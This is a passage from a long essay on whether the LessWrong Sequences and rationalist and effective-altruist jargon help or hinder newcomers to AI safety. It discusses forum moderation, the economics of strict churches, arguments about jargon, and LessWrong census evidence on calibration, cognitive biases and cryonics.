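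Brennan sought out groups that had gone wrong, so the interviews can't show how common such readers are. Brennan calls the community as a whole "remarkably functional", credits it with being early and right about both COVID-19 and the threat from AI, and notes that Yudkowsky shows little interest in leading anyone. One interviewee thought that the early community had helped struggling newcomers get established and that the same people had later denied that help to others, but Brennan wasn't sure about that.

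### The case for keeping people out

Some defenders agree that the vocabulary and the reading list put people off, and think this is good for the community. A LessWrong user argued this in a 2012 post called *Our Phyg Is Not Exclusive Enough*. "Phyg" is "cult" in a simple letter-swapping cipher, which users had half-jokingly adopted so that search engines wouldn't connect the forum with the word. The LessWrong Wiki had a page called *Phyg*, whose first line said roughly that Less Wrong "may or may not be" one.

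The author was tired of confident posts about AI and philosophy from people who hadn't read the forum's earlier discussions of those subjects. Sympathisers wanted to stop repeating the same arguments and move on to new ones. One said they would gladly accept a risk of being banned if an equal percentage of the worst comments were removed, such as a 10% risk in return for removing the worst 10%.

The most direct objection came from a lawyer who had read most of the core posts but not the full Sequences in order, and who cared about cognitive biases, not AI. He wrote that a higher bar would exclude people like him, and that the forum would be giving up its mission of making the public saner in exchange for better technical discussion. The author answered that he had proposed no ban, and that he didn't mind people who hadn't read everything as long as they didn't say anything stupid. Another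 user said newcomers already faced a barrier, because fear of downvotes had long kept that user from even saying hello. RationalWiki, a site run by sceptics of the community, had earlier put the full series at around a million words, about twice the length of *The Lord of the Rings*, and translated "You should try reading the sequences" as an obscenity.

A commenter in the effective altruism movement defended the barrier on different grounds. The commenter welcomed efforts to learn from outsiders who don't talk about "bayesian updates", but thought it "extremely dangerous" to make the movement less elitist, nerdy and full of jargon in order to widen its appeal. They compared the movement to coffee, which is bitter and gives some people palpitations, but which nobody would improve by adding apple juice for those who dislike the taste. In their view, odd shared documents and the exclusivity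 created by jargon hold the movement together, and without them everyone would drift off to other interests. They offered this as an intuition and gave no evidence from movements that had tried to widen their appeal in this way. Someone who replied agreed with most of the argument but found some of the jargon "plain silly", because it made reasoning harder to share even among members.

### Why strict churches might thrive

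A body of theory supports that intuition. The economist Laurence Iannaccone asked why people join churches that forbid ordinary pleasures when less demanding churches are available. His *Extremism and the Economics of Religion* (2012) summarises an answer he first modelled twenty years earlier.

Members of a congregation produce most of its benefits together. They sing, visit the sick, find each other jobs and help each other's children marry. Anyone can therefore take the benefits and contribute little, which economists call free-riding. If enough people do this, services become listless and members stop helping each other. Leaders can't easily measure devotion, so they can't just expel the half-hearted. They can instead demand a visible sacrifice, such as wearing distinctive clothes, following a restricted diet or giving up alcohol.

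The demand helps in two ways. People who wanted only the benefits decide that membership isn't worth it and stay away. Those who join look odd and can't drink, which makes ordinary social life more awkward, so they spend more time and effort inside the group. A demand can therefore leave members better off even if it is useless in itself.

A post on Oxford University Press's blog (2013) describes a laboratory test in which players could keep money or give it to their group, where the experimenters multiplied it for everyone's benefit. Players could also choose their group, and in the "high sacrifice" groups every dollar a player kept was worth only fifty-five cents. Someone who joined one of these groups with ten dollars would lose $4.50 by keeping it all and nothing by giving it all away. Free-riders tended to avoid these groups, and the people who joined them gave more.

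Iannaccone thinks the same thing happens in fraternities, military units, political movements and even competing schools of academic thought. The sociologist Gerald Marwell questioned his account of churches in a 1996 reply, *We Still Don't Know if Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*.

The theory implies that reading the Sequences could help hold a community together even if the essays were useless. People who defend the Sequences therefore can't cite a loyal, hard-working community of readers as evidence that the essays taught them anything, since forty hours of useless reading might have had the same effect.

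### The gates on the forums

LessWrong has become stricter. In April 2023 its staff wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many recent arrivals seemed to have come to discuss AI and had no particular attachment to the forum's standards of argument. The trend had been growing for years and had become much more extreme in the previous few months, so the staff planned to tighten moderation and set out clearer principles.

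Under the resulting rules, moderators may reject a newcomer's post if it seems to contain reasoning mistakes "covered in The Sequences". They may also ask people to post elsewhere if their comments ignore the background that a discussion assumes, and they limit how often some users can post. One moderator wrote that nearly all users were sincerely trying, but that this wasn't enough because many sincere people don't fit the forum's particular culture. The staff also created a section for rejected content, announced on LessWrong's *LW Moderation* page, where outsiders can see what they turn away.

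A participant in the discussion of *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* thought it was reasonable to send newcomers away to read the answers to common objections first. The participant said newcomers kept asking how a computer could do any harm when "we can just unplug it", an argument on which regular users had already spent hundreds or thousands of hours. The participant still wanted newcomers to challenge basic assumptions, as long as they weren't repeating what the last dozen arrivals had said.

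Under these rules, users should give their reasons, say what would change their mind and make concrete predictions. The tester from Manchester could do all of this in his own words, since no rule requires him to say "crux". The reading matters more than the vocabulary, because a moderator who believes the Sequences settled a question may take a newcomer's disagreement for a mistake. In the 2012 discussion, one user said that the forum treated intelligent criticism politely but rarely absorbed it. The user added that nobody had repudiated any major point of the Sequences, although a work of that length must contain some errors.

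Language can still be a barrier. When the staff asked for comments on the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, one person reminded them that new users know none of the jargon and that some are not native English speakers. The forum now also tells people not to post in the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. This rule is sensible, but it most affects people who use an assistant to tidy up their English. In the thread *LW account restricted*, a commenter accepted that the team could aim for high-level discussion but thought it should state that goal openly.

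The moderators have been hard on regulars too. In 2023 they spent time dealing with clashes between Said Achmiz and Duncan Sabien, and they later banned Achmiz. LessWrong's list of moderation posts includes a fifty-minute read about the ban, published by another user in May 2026.

The Alignment Forum is harder to enter, since existing members must trust the applicant. Its administrators watch both it and LessWrong, and may offer full membership to someone whose LessWrong comments they repeatedly promote. One would-be contributor described a failed attempt on the EA Forum. They wrote to the moderators through the site's chat tool, exchanged messages with one who then stopped replying, emailed the team without getting an answer, commented in an open thread, and at some point lost their account. They saw this as a systematic problem of gatekeeping. The moderators may have had good reasons, and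 one person's account of their own ban is weak evidence, but it does show how much depends on a few people's attention.

### Is a research field like a strict church?

Iannaccone's theory fits AI safety in one important respect. He points out that believers can't check whether a religion delivers what it promises, so they rely on the sincerity of fellow members. People who fund research to prevent an AI catastrophe have a similar problem, because the catastrophe hasn't happened and may never happen for reasons unrelated to the research. The researchers' sincerity therefore matters a lot to them. For years, joining the field was good evidence of sincerity, since anyone who joined had to put up with colleagues who thought the subject ridiculous. Now that the field has money and prestige, joining is weaker evidence. Iannaccone quotes historians of nineteenth-century communes who found that prosperity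 attracted members without "the enthusiasm and faith of the earlier ones", and AI safety is probably vulnerable to the same problem.

The comparison fails in other respects. Churches demand sacrifices because they can't observe devotion directly, but researchers produce papers, code and experiments that others can read and rerun, and a programme like MATS can score applicants on research skills. The theory fits the forum itself better. The shared good there is the conversation, each careless comment wastes many readers' time, and nobody can see whether a newcomer did the reading before posting.

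A useful test of commitment must also be harder for the uncommitted than for the committed. Forty hours of reading is hardest for people with little spare time, however much they care about AI, and very easy for someone who enjoys long essays. The vocabulary is an even worse test. A church member has to wear the odd clothes every day, but a careerist can learn to say "update" in a minute, and any current language model can write a cover letter that uses the vocabulary throughout.

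A strict church benefits when its members feel awkward among outsiders, but AI safety depends on outsiders, because ministers have to act on its findings and academics have to check them. Iannaccone adds that strict groups offer most to people with few opportunities elsewhere. If the same holds for a research field, people with the best alternatives, such as professors and senior security engineers, will be the first to walk away from an arbitrary barrier.

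McBride argued in *Why churches need free-riders* (2015) that churches may need to let some free-riders in, because people give more to a congregation the longer they have been exposed to it. A church that tolerates half-hearted newcomers is making a risky investment in later members, and a strict church refuses the riskier investments. His earlier paper *Club Mormon* studied the Latter-day Saints. According to *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (2014), a blog post about an interview with him, the Latter-day Saints get high participation from unpaid volunteers and also work with free-riders to draw them further in. Some of this year's fellowship graduates will care about AI safety only after they have worked on it for a while, and a few may read the Sequences then.

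## The case for keeping the ideas and changing the words

People who take the middle position accept most of what defenders say about the ideas and much of what critics say about the vocabulary. They want newcomers to know that a belief should predict something and that it helps to ask what would change a colleague's mind, but they don't much care whether newcomers know LessWrong's terms for these ideas.

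David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, wrote in April 2025 that he didn't need applicants to know the in-group language, as long as they took AI risk seriously and had thought about it. He was commenting on gergo's *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (2025), a post of advice for job seekers. When gergo assumed that he would still want applicants to know terms like "takeoff speed" and "moral patienthood" (having interests that matter morally), Kristoffersson answered that he had written "language" and gergo had written "concepts", "and these are not the same". He wants applicants to know that AI might advance very fast, but they don't need to know the phrase "takeoff speed". He also thought that anyone interested in his group's jobs would probably grasp moral patienthood without having met the term.

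He did expect applicants to know about "x-risk" (existential risk), and he said the answer varied with the role. He also warned that he might be in a minority among hiring managers and told readers not to give his view too much weight.

Knowing the name of a concept is different from understanding it. The device tester from Manchester would have no views on "takeoff speeds", but he might talk for an hour if asked how much time there would be to test AI systems if they improved tenfold in a year. Akash, by contrast, had been hearing the slogans in Berkeley for months before he read the essays behind them. An interviewer who listens for the terms could misjudge both of them.

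Plain words may matter more in a field with strange claims. In Slate Star Codex's *Style Guide* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander repeated the saying "Never offend people with style when you can offend them with substance". Readers have limited patience, so a writer whose subject already bothers them shouldn't also bother them with odd phrasing. Alexander was thinking of subjects like game theory, where a writer can easily sound like "an evil robot trying to reduce all of life to numbers". A minister being told that AI might kill everyone would have even less patience for odd phrasing.

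### When a word is worth having

In *Against jargon* (2017), Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later joined the AI company Anthropic, considers when a new term is worth introducing. She begins with George Orwell's rule that a writer should never use a jargon word if an everyday one will do. But she doesn't want to ban new words, since nobody could go on calling gold "that sparkly yellow stuff" forever. A short name saves a group time and lets people build further ideas that would be baffling with every part spelled out, which is why economists say "Pareto efficient" for a situation where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

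Askell uses "jargon" in a narrower sense than the neutral one used so far. For her, a new term is jargon when the drawbacks of creating or using it in a given context outweigh the benefits, so the same phrase can be jargon for one audience but not another. Lawyers can say "equitable relief" to each other, but a politician who says it to voters is using jargon.

She lists six drawbacks of new terms. They make a community harder to join and can seem alienating or just weird to outsiders. They also make it harder for two groups to understand each other. A doctor may doubt the competence of someone who has never heard of actinic keratosis, a skin condition, while the other person wonders what half the doctor's words mean.

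The remaining problems affect insiders too. A name can make a vague idea feel solid, so people talk past each other without noticing. It can make an idea seem more important than it is, just because it has a name. It can also work like a patent on an old idea. Askell imagines someone coining "glopping" for debating an issue while one participant is emotional or defensive. "Avoid glopping" sounds like a discovery, and people start to feel that they can't give the old advice without mentioning glopping. The philosophy student who objected to Yudkowsky's "requiredism" made a similar complaint.

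Askell did not measure any of these costs, and she points out an exception to the first. If an idea is central to a community, a name for it can make the community easier to join, because a newcomer can see that there is something to learn.

She ends with five questions to ask before coining a term and three to ask before using one. The table below applies them to a term from the Sequences, "inferential distance" (the number of steps between speaker and listener).

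| Question | Answer for "inferential distance" |
|---|---|
| *Before coining it* | |
| Is the idea useful, and slow to explain without a name? | Yes. It comes up whenever specialists talk to anyone else. |
| Are people likely to build on it? | Yes. Yudkowsky's advice to start further back than seems necessary builds on it. |
| Did the author define it in plain English and admit any vagueness? | Partly. "Number of steps" is plain, but nobody can count the steps. |
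| Is the name close to an ordinary description? | Not very. "Missing background" would give a stranger roughly the right idea. |
| Could it be costly with a wider audience? | Yes. Many people would take "there's a large inferential distance between us" as an insult. |
| *Before using it* | |
| Does everyone here know it? | Most people on LessWrong do. A minister's staff don't. |
| Is the idea precise enough that people won't talk past each other? | Yes, for everyday purposes. |
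| Is there a more accessible way to say it? | Usually. "I've skipped some steps" will do. |

If these answers are right, Yudkowsky had a good reason to name the idea but could have picked a better name. LessWrong users can reasonably keep using the term among themselves, but almost anywhere else it is jargon in Askell's sense. "I've skipped some steps" is also better because it puts the blame on the speaker. Someone who likes the term more might answer a few of the questions differently, so the test is mostly useful for getting people to give reasons.

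Behavioural scientists at the University of Stirling make a similar distinction in *Jargon*, their guidance for writers. They welcome any term that names a concept with no other name, such as "loss aversion", people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. They call a term "identity-reinforcing" if a more widely understood alternative exists, and generally advise against using it, though they accept that a writer may sometimes want the signal it sends.

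### Words that hide disagreement

Defenders of the vocabulary say it helps people find out where they disagree. An EA Forum user argued almost the opposite in *The Case for Reducing EA Jargon & How to Do It* (2021). Effective altruists call a problem "neglected" if too few resources go to it, and the author found five things that a person might mean by saying that factory farming is neglected:

- too few people or organisations outside effective altruism work on it
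- few people or organisations inside effective altruism work on it
- it gets too little money
- too few people work on it
- too few people with a particular set of skills work on it

Two people can agree that factory farming is neglected while one wants to raise money and the other wants to recruit lawyers. New members also tend to nod along because they don't want to admit they are confused. The author heard more disagreement when avoiding jargon, and counted this as a benefit, since people who never hear objections can't correct their mistakes. This is one person's impression, but a group could easily test it by running the same discussion with and without jargon.

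The author also expected plain messages to spread faster and with less distortion, especially when a journalist passes them on. Jargon can still help if the speaker is confident that listeners know the term, understand it the same way and would admit confusion, but the author thought such cases were the exception. Much of the proposed remedy is to ask people what they mean. At meetings of the University of Pennsylvania's effective altruism group, the author sometimes asked what a speaker meant by "longtermism", the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, and found that this rarely wasted much time. In another exercise, members spend five or ten minutes writing their own definitions of the same terms and then compare them. Safety researchers could do the same with "alignment".

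Insiders also misuse their own terms. Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, collected examples in *3 suggestions about jargon in EA* (2020). "Existential risk" includes extinction, but also a permanent dictatorship or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Aird often came across people who used it to mean only extinction. This confused outsiders for no benefit, since "extinction risk" would have been clear, and it made the other catastrophes easier to forget.

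His second example is the "unilateralist's curse", a term from a paper by Bostrom and two colleagues. Suppose five well-meaning laboratories make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has a 10% chance of misjudging this, independently of the others, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The curse is that well-meaning people who each act on their own judgement will act too often. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Aird had seen people use the term for the broader idea that harm becomes more likely as more people become able to cause it. That idea also covers terrorists and careless people, and it is easy to put in ordinary words.

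Aird suspects that people pick up terms second-hand and that the meanings shift as the terms are passed on. He suggests reading the source that introduced a term before using it, and trying to say the same thing without it, if only in one's head. Someone who can't may not know what the term means. But he didn't find it easy to tell misuse from ordinary loose usage. He gave "cluelessness", a philosophers' term about the unpredictable effects of our actions, as another example, and a commenter replied that philosophers don't agree on what it means either.

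These mistakes count against the argument that special terms keep ideas exact. "Existential risk" has a published definition and is central to the movement, but people inside the movement still got it wrong.

### Who responds to insider language

In October 2020 Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote *When you shouldn't use EA jargon and how to avoid it*, a talk for a student conference. He thought the jargon of effective altruism (EA) was sometimes useful but that people should mostly give up certain words, and he urged common language most strongly with audiences outside the movement. He suggested replacing "updated" with "changed my mind" and "grok", a word from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, with "deeply understand". He also warned against using jargon for "naughty reasons", such as to feel clever, to look like an insider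 or to make an idea harder to challenge.

A relative newcomer told Wiblin that the jargon had been off-putting and had left them "feeling like an idiot" and looking things up later. The newcomer wanted the movement to become as broad as possible. Wiblin said he would prefer a smaller one but still thought jargon was bad, because "Using jargon doesn't disproportionately appeal to the people we want." He thought the most capable people are too busy to work out what a group means, and are also more secure, so they have no interest in signalling that they belong.

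If Wiblin is right, the vocabulary keeps out the wrong people. It would then fail even as a deliberate filter, which is how the commenter who compared the movement to bitter coffee saw it. Wiblin gave no evidence, but Iannaccone's work on strict groups suggests the same conclusion.

The best counter-evidence from the movement is also weak. A commenter on *The Case for Reducing EA Jargon* had run social media polls in which readers consistently asked for more jargon. The commenter thought people overestimate the harm jargon does to hypothetical "other people", but conceded that the polls reached only people who already followed them. The polls would therefore have missed people whom the jargon had driven away. The commenter also conceded that the point was weaker for someone who runs a university group.

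Explaining every term can put people off too. Aird's second suggestion is to explain a term, or link to an explanation, on first use. A commenter warned that a woman or an older person who gets an unprompted explanation may wonder whether a young man would have got one. They may also be using the jargon because others don't immediately assume they belong. Aird agreed that it was a matter of judgement. In conversation he recommends explaining very briefly or asking whether someone has come across the term. In writing he often just adds a link, which leaves the choice to the reader. *Terms to clarify when discussing EA* (2022) follows the same approach, and its list includes "update" and "prior" (what a person believed before seeing the evidence).

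Aird's last suggestion is to stop implying that a concept came from effective altruism when it didn't. He once watched an experienced member explain a very common idea from economics as "a concept from EA" to a newcomer with a background in economics, who clearly found this strange. Mistakes like that are most likely to put off people with expertise from other fields.

### What a paraphrase can lose

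One of LessWrong's developers disagreed with Wiblin, while accepting that writers should cut terms their audience won't understand and that his advice suited public speaking. The developer argued that people can switch between vocabularies only to a limited extent, and that most of the time they write and think at once, without editing afterward. Someone who gives up a word in public will therefore probably give it up in private too. *The Case for Reducing EA Jargon* is a small piece of evidence that switching is hard, because it opens with the complaint that jargon makes it harder to "update our models of the world", a phrase that is itself jargon.

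The developer's first objection was that paraphrases lose meaning. "I've changed my mind" is the wrong phrase for someone whose estimate has risen from 10% to 20%, and "updated" also lets a speaker say that an estimate has gone up without committing to a new figure. This is a good objection to Wiblin's substitute but a weaker one to the general approach, since the plain English "I think it's more likely than I did before" can also describe a small increase without giving a figure.

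Other defenders share the second objection, which is harder to answer. The developer thought that people who say "giving the best defence of a position" instead of "steelmanning" will less often notice when they could do it or when someone else is doing it. Another defender argued that an unfamiliar word shows readers that an idea is new, and that if the idea is put in familiar words, they may fit it into an old way of thinking without noticing.

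Askell would keep a name but choose one whose meaning a stranger can roughly guess, which is why she prefers "emotionally charged debating" to "glopping". The developer's second example suggests that this can work. Rationalists use "Moloch", the name of an ancient god, for situations in which everyone follows their own incentives and ends up worse off. The developer feared that people who said "coordination problems" instead would keep looking for villains. But "coordination problem" is also a name, and economists who use it notice such problems well enough. "Steelman" is harder to replace, because plain English has no equally short verb with that meaning.

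The people in this exchange offered only their own experience as evidence. It also seems unlikely that every term in the vocabulary is useful. *Native languages in the EA community* (2021), a post on the EA Forum, traces some of the movement's habits of speech, such as rationalist jargon and references to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, to its history.

### Articles that stand alone

LessWrong users tried changing the words in 2010, when one of them announced a competition for an article on choosing charities by how much good they do. The user had a friend who was thinking of leaving management consultancy for eco-tourism to make the world a better place, and couldn't find a suitable article to send him. Entries had to be under 1,800 words and use no unexplained LessWrong terms, such as "utilons" (units of good done). Linking to posts that explained the jargon was "NOT OK". Another user put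 up $100. When someone suggested an existing essay from the forum, the organiser objected that it opened with AI, which would put people off, and used terms like "fun theory".

One of the two joint winners headed their entry *Using a throwaway account to keep judging unbiased*. It asks the reader to imagine that the best Arctic explorers all agree that good boots, a good coat and good food keep people alive. Then there is one right answer about what to buy, whatever the buyer likes. In the same way, the writer argued, the best charity is the one that helps the most people the most per dollar. Some readers thought the essay should have had more links to LessWrong.

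The author was Scott Alexander. The Centre for Effective Altruism reprinted the essay in its *EA Handbook* (2015) and announced another contest a year later, hoping for a similar result. Its staff called the essay "now-classic" in the announcement, *$250 donation for best EA intro essay* (2016). Alexander is an unusually good writer, though, and he had a single idea to explain.

The contest led one commenter to propose rewriting all of LessWrong's central insights with as little jargon as possible, an exercise the commenter called "inferential distance golf". A writer wins by getting a smart reader to the same idea with fewer new terms, such as four instead of six. Others doubted that every post in the Sequences could be rewritten to stand alone. One said that "things do build" but strongly suspected that the basic insights would survive such treatment. Someone else proposed replacing the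 links with short summaries. AI safety now gets many newcomers with doctorates or demanding careers, and another commenter thought a rewrite was possible for such readers because a writer could assume they knew some mathematics and what counts as a sound argument.

The doubters are right that some of the ideas depend on others. Conservation of Expected Evidence makes little sense to someone who doesn't know how evidence changes a probability, so a stand-alone version would be longer because it would have to explain that too. But statistics textbooks handle this by teaching the simpler idea first. A student can follow the example of the neighbour and her piano without learning the title of either essay.

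## Do people who read the Sequences reason better?

LessWrong users have tried several times to find out whether reading the Sequences improves reasoning, usually by adding puzzles and predictions to the forum's census. People who had read more of the essays did clearly better on a set of puzzles in 2012, but a later check on six predictions and estimates found almost no difference. In both cases respondents had chosen how much to read, so good reasoners may have read more of the essays without reasoning any better as a result.

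### How to measure calibration

Calibration is easier to measure than most reasoning skills. A tester collects claims from one person, each with a probability, groups them by confidence and counts how many in each group turned out true. The test needs many claims because luck can skew the results of a short list. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten claims at 80% confidence will get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and will get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

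Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the probability that the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecaster's probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 or 0. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast rain for the same four days.

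| Day | Did it rain? | Ana's forecast | Her squared error | Ben's forecast | His squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 100% | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.0825 | | 0.25 |

Ben was exactly right on three days out of four, but his one confident mistake gave him the same score as someone who said 50% every day. Ana was never more than 80% sure, and her score was about a third of his.

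The Brier score depends on knowledge as well as calibration. In a city where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones, and scores 0.25. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, since anyone can get close to a perfect zero by predicting that the sun will rise. So a score of 0.21 means little until you compare it with other people's scores on the same questions.

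### The 2012 puzzles

The best survey evidence in favour of the Sequences comes from the 2012 census, for which CFAR contributed five questions from research on cognitive biases. At least one of them was answered by 1,101 people. CFAR's analyst ranked respondents by their involvement in the forum, combining how much of the Sequences they had read, how long they had been around, how they used the site, whether they went to meetups, and their karma (points from other users' votes for their posts).

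In one question, Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, but most people say there isn't enough information, because they don't know whether Anne is married. If she is, she is a married person looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her.

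Another question was which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are girls. The answer is the smaller one, because small samples stray further from the average. It would have about 55 such days, and the larger one about 25.

The other three questions were about waiting for money, choosing a migraine drug and guessing the height of the tallest redwood. Before guessing the height, respondents generated a random number and said whether the tree was taller or shorter than that many feet. People's guesses usually drift towards such a number, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

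| Question | Earlier study | Least involved third | Most involved third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne: answered "yes" | 13% | 31% | 58% |
| Preferred $75 in 60 days to $55 today | about 47% | 90% | 93% |
| Chose the smaller hospital | 22% | 75% | 93% |
| Chose the dearer, more effective migraine drug | not known | 44% | 57% |
| Redwood: rise in guess when the random number was 100 higher | 55 feet | 9 feet | 17 feet |

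LessWrong users did better than the participants in the earlier studies on all four questions that allow a comparison. More involved users also did much better than less involved ones on the Anne and hospital questions, and adjusting for respondents' reported IQ and university admission test scores shrank the gap on the Anne question only from 27 to 24 points. On the four questions other than the redwood one, people who had read nearly all of the Sequences gave the less biased answer 75% of the time, compared with 57% for people who had never heard of them.

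The migraine question is weaker evidence than it looks. Drug A cost $350 a year and cut the patient's migraines from 100 to 30. Drugs B and C each cost $100, but B cut them to 50 and C only to 60. C was therefore worse than B, and researchers have found that a decoy like this makes people favour B. They normally compare the answers with those of a second group shown only A and B, but the census had no such group. Compared with B, drug A prevented 20 more migraines for an extra $250, or about $4 per hour of severe pain avoided. As one user pointed out, LessWrong writers have long told readers to put a price on their time, and people who do that will tend to pick A whether or not decoys affect them.

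The redwood result doesn't support the claim that reading the Sequences improves reasoning. The most involved users were, if anything, more swayed by the random number, although the difference was well within chance. The earlier study is also a poor comparison because its participants didn't know that the number was arbitrary. In experiments where the number was openly drawn at random, guesses rose by about 28 to 36 feet.

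Another worry was that keen users had tried harder, since the survey was untimed and they may have cared more about doing well. One user tested this by counting the census questions each person left blank. People who got the Anne question right left 16.7 blank on average, and people who got it wrong left 17.7, a difference that could easily be chance. This is some evidence that effort doesn't explain the gap, though blank answers are only a rough measure of effort and the user checked only one puzzle.

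The wording may explain part of it. One person who got the Anne question wrong said they would have got it right if it had been about coins showing heads or tails, because they would have recognised it as a maths problem. Someone who reads many essays about logic puzzles may recognise one more quickly without being any better at noticing the same pattern in an argument at work.

### Cryonics and credulity

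In 2014, Scott Alexander, who ran the LessWrong census at the time, used it to answer the common jibe that rationalists are gullible. Critics pointed to cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Most people think it won't work, but LessWrong users signed up for it far more often than the general public.

Alexander compared 93 newcomers with 134 veterans. The newcomers had been in the community for less than six months and had no karma, and only 20 had read at least a quarter of the Sequences. The veterans had been there for more than two years and had over 1,000 karma, and about two thirds had read nearly everything. On average, newcomers gave a frozen person a 21% chance of revival and veterans gave 15%. But 13% of the veterans had signed up for cryonics, and none of the newcomers had. The previous year's census had the same pattern,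 with averages of 15% and 12%.

He concluded that veterans were less credulous and also more willing to act on an idea that probably wouldn't work but would be very valuable if it did. If he was right, they had learned a useful habit, because many good decisions involve small chances of large gains.

However, group averages can't show that the sceptical veterans were the ones signing up. *LessWrong and cryonics*, an analysis by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, explains this problem and quotes a user who split the veterans by whether they had signed up. Those who hadn't signed up gave cryonics a 12% chance on average, while those who had signed up gave it 26%. For example, if two of ten veterans think the chance is 60% and sign up, and the other eight think it is 4% and don't, the group's average is about 15%, lower than the newcomers' 21%. A fifth of the group has signed up, but neither of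 those two people thought the chance was small.

Gwern then pooled the censuses from 2009 to 2014, which gave 3,920 responses, but only 64% included all three answers needed for the analysis. Among those, karma had a correlation of 0.06 with being keen to sign up for cryonics and −0.04 with the estimated chance of revival, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. A few users had enormous karma and most had none, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is, but the relationship is still weak.

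There were other possible explanations. Veterans were probably older and could better afford the fees, and they may have joined the community because they already liked futuristic ideas. They had also spent years among people who recommended cryonics, and may have been following the crowd. Because nobody knows whether cryonics works, the census couldn't show which group's estimate was better. A commenter has since noted that Alexander no longer endorses the post.

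### The calibration questions

The organiser of the 2024 census wanted to know whether anything in the rationalist community, including the Sequences, makes people more rational. The analysis covered three kinds of test. The organiser called it a fishing expedition because it involved looking for patterns in many places without fixing hypotheses in advance.

The 2024 calibration question was how many interconnected railway stations the Tokyo area has. The answer was 882, and the median guess was 200. On average, respondents gave themselves about a 20% chance of being within 10% of the truth. If the 240 respondents had been well calibrated, about 48 would have been that close, but none were. Everyone answered the same question, so one surprising fact about Tokyo made them all wrong together, and the result is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems. The organiser admitted that the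 question was a bad choice.

The organiser went back to the 2023 census for a better test. It had six usable questions. Four asked for predictions about 2024, such as whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 that year and whether the Dow Jones share index would be higher in July than the previous December. The other two asked respondents how likely it was that their IQ was above the survey median and that their guess of a Mars rover's weight was within 10%. Only 80 of the 558 respondents answered all six.

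The 80 forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.213. The 35 who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences averaged 0.212, which puts the other 45 at about 0.214. With so few people, the difference between the two groups could be off by about 0.033 in either direction, so a gap of 0.002 is almost no evidence that either group forecasts better. The best forecaster (0.088) had read less than a quarter of the Sequences, and the worst (0.443) had read all or nearly all of them. People who had been in the community for more than five years did slightly better, at 0.202, but this could also be chance.

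### The conjunction fallacy and circular prices

The chance that two events both happen can't be higher than the chance of either one, but people often judge that it is. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. To test for it without making the test obvious, the organiser of the 2024 census split respondents by whether their date of birth was odd or even. One half estimated the chances of two events separately, one involving Donald Trump's tariffs and the other spending cuts by DOGE, his government efficiency initiative. The other half estimated the chance that both would happen.

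Respondents asked only about the cuts gave them a 23.1% chance on average, while those asked about the cuts and the tariffs together gave 25.9%. These averages are inconsistent, because two events happening together can't be more likely than either one happening. Among people who had read nearly all the Sequences, the averages were consistent, at 22.7% for the cuts and 19.1% for both. Without those readers, the averages were about 23% for the cuts and 30% for both.

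This is the most favourable result for the Sequences in the 2024 census, and it would probably be statistically significant by conventional standards if it were the only comparison. But the organiser made about eighteen comparisons, across six groups and three kinds of test, and some of those will look significant by chance. People who had been in the community for more than five years committed the conjunction fallacy on average, which counts against the idea that long exposure cures it. The Sequences also discuss the fallacy by name, so readers may have learned to spot this particular fallacy, and some respondents did suspect that the questions were a trick.

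The last test looked for prices that contradict each other. Suppose you would give two bicycles for a laptop, two laptops for a car, and two cars for a bicycle. Someone could then get you to trade eight bicycles for four laptops, the laptops for two cars, and the cars for one bicycle, so you would lose seven bicycles through trades you agreed to.

The census had four questions that formed a similar loop. By the median answers, respondents would pay $5 for a month of LessWrong and $20,000 for five extra IQ points, a year of using language models was worth 0.65 IQ points, and a month of LessWrong was worth 0.9 times as much as a month of those models. Those answers imply that one IQ point is worth $4,000, a year of language models $2,600, and a month of them about $217. A month of LessWrong should then be worth about $195, which is 39 times the median answer of $5.

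The organiser worked out this ratio for each of the 73 people who had answered all four questions. A perfectly consistent person would score 1. The median was 33 for everyone and 38 for the 36 who had read nearly all the Sequences, so the readers were no more consistent. Much of the inconsistency probably came from the questions, which were about different lengths of time and numbers of IQ points. Someone who would pay a lot to gain five points might not mind losing half of one.

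The organiser repeated the test in the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) with consistent wording, and asked people who only half identified as rationalists to take part as a comparison group. The survey closed in January 2026, but the analysis the organiser planned to publish later that month doesn't seem to have appeared. The new version also had problems. Respondents had to guess a date to within 10%, so for the year of American independence any answer from about 1600 to 1950 would have counted as correct.

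### Why the surveys can't show that reading helped

The biggest problem is the selection effect. Imagine that 200 people start reading the Sequences. Half are good at puzzles and solve 80% of them, and the other half solve 40%. Suppose reading the essays improves nobody's score, but people who like puzzles also like long essays about reasoning, so 60 of the good solvers finish and only 20 of the others do. The finishers would then solve 70% of the puzzles and the people who gave up would solve 53%. Reading caused none of this 17-point gap, which is about as large as the 2012 gap between people who had read all of the Sequences and people who had never heard of them.

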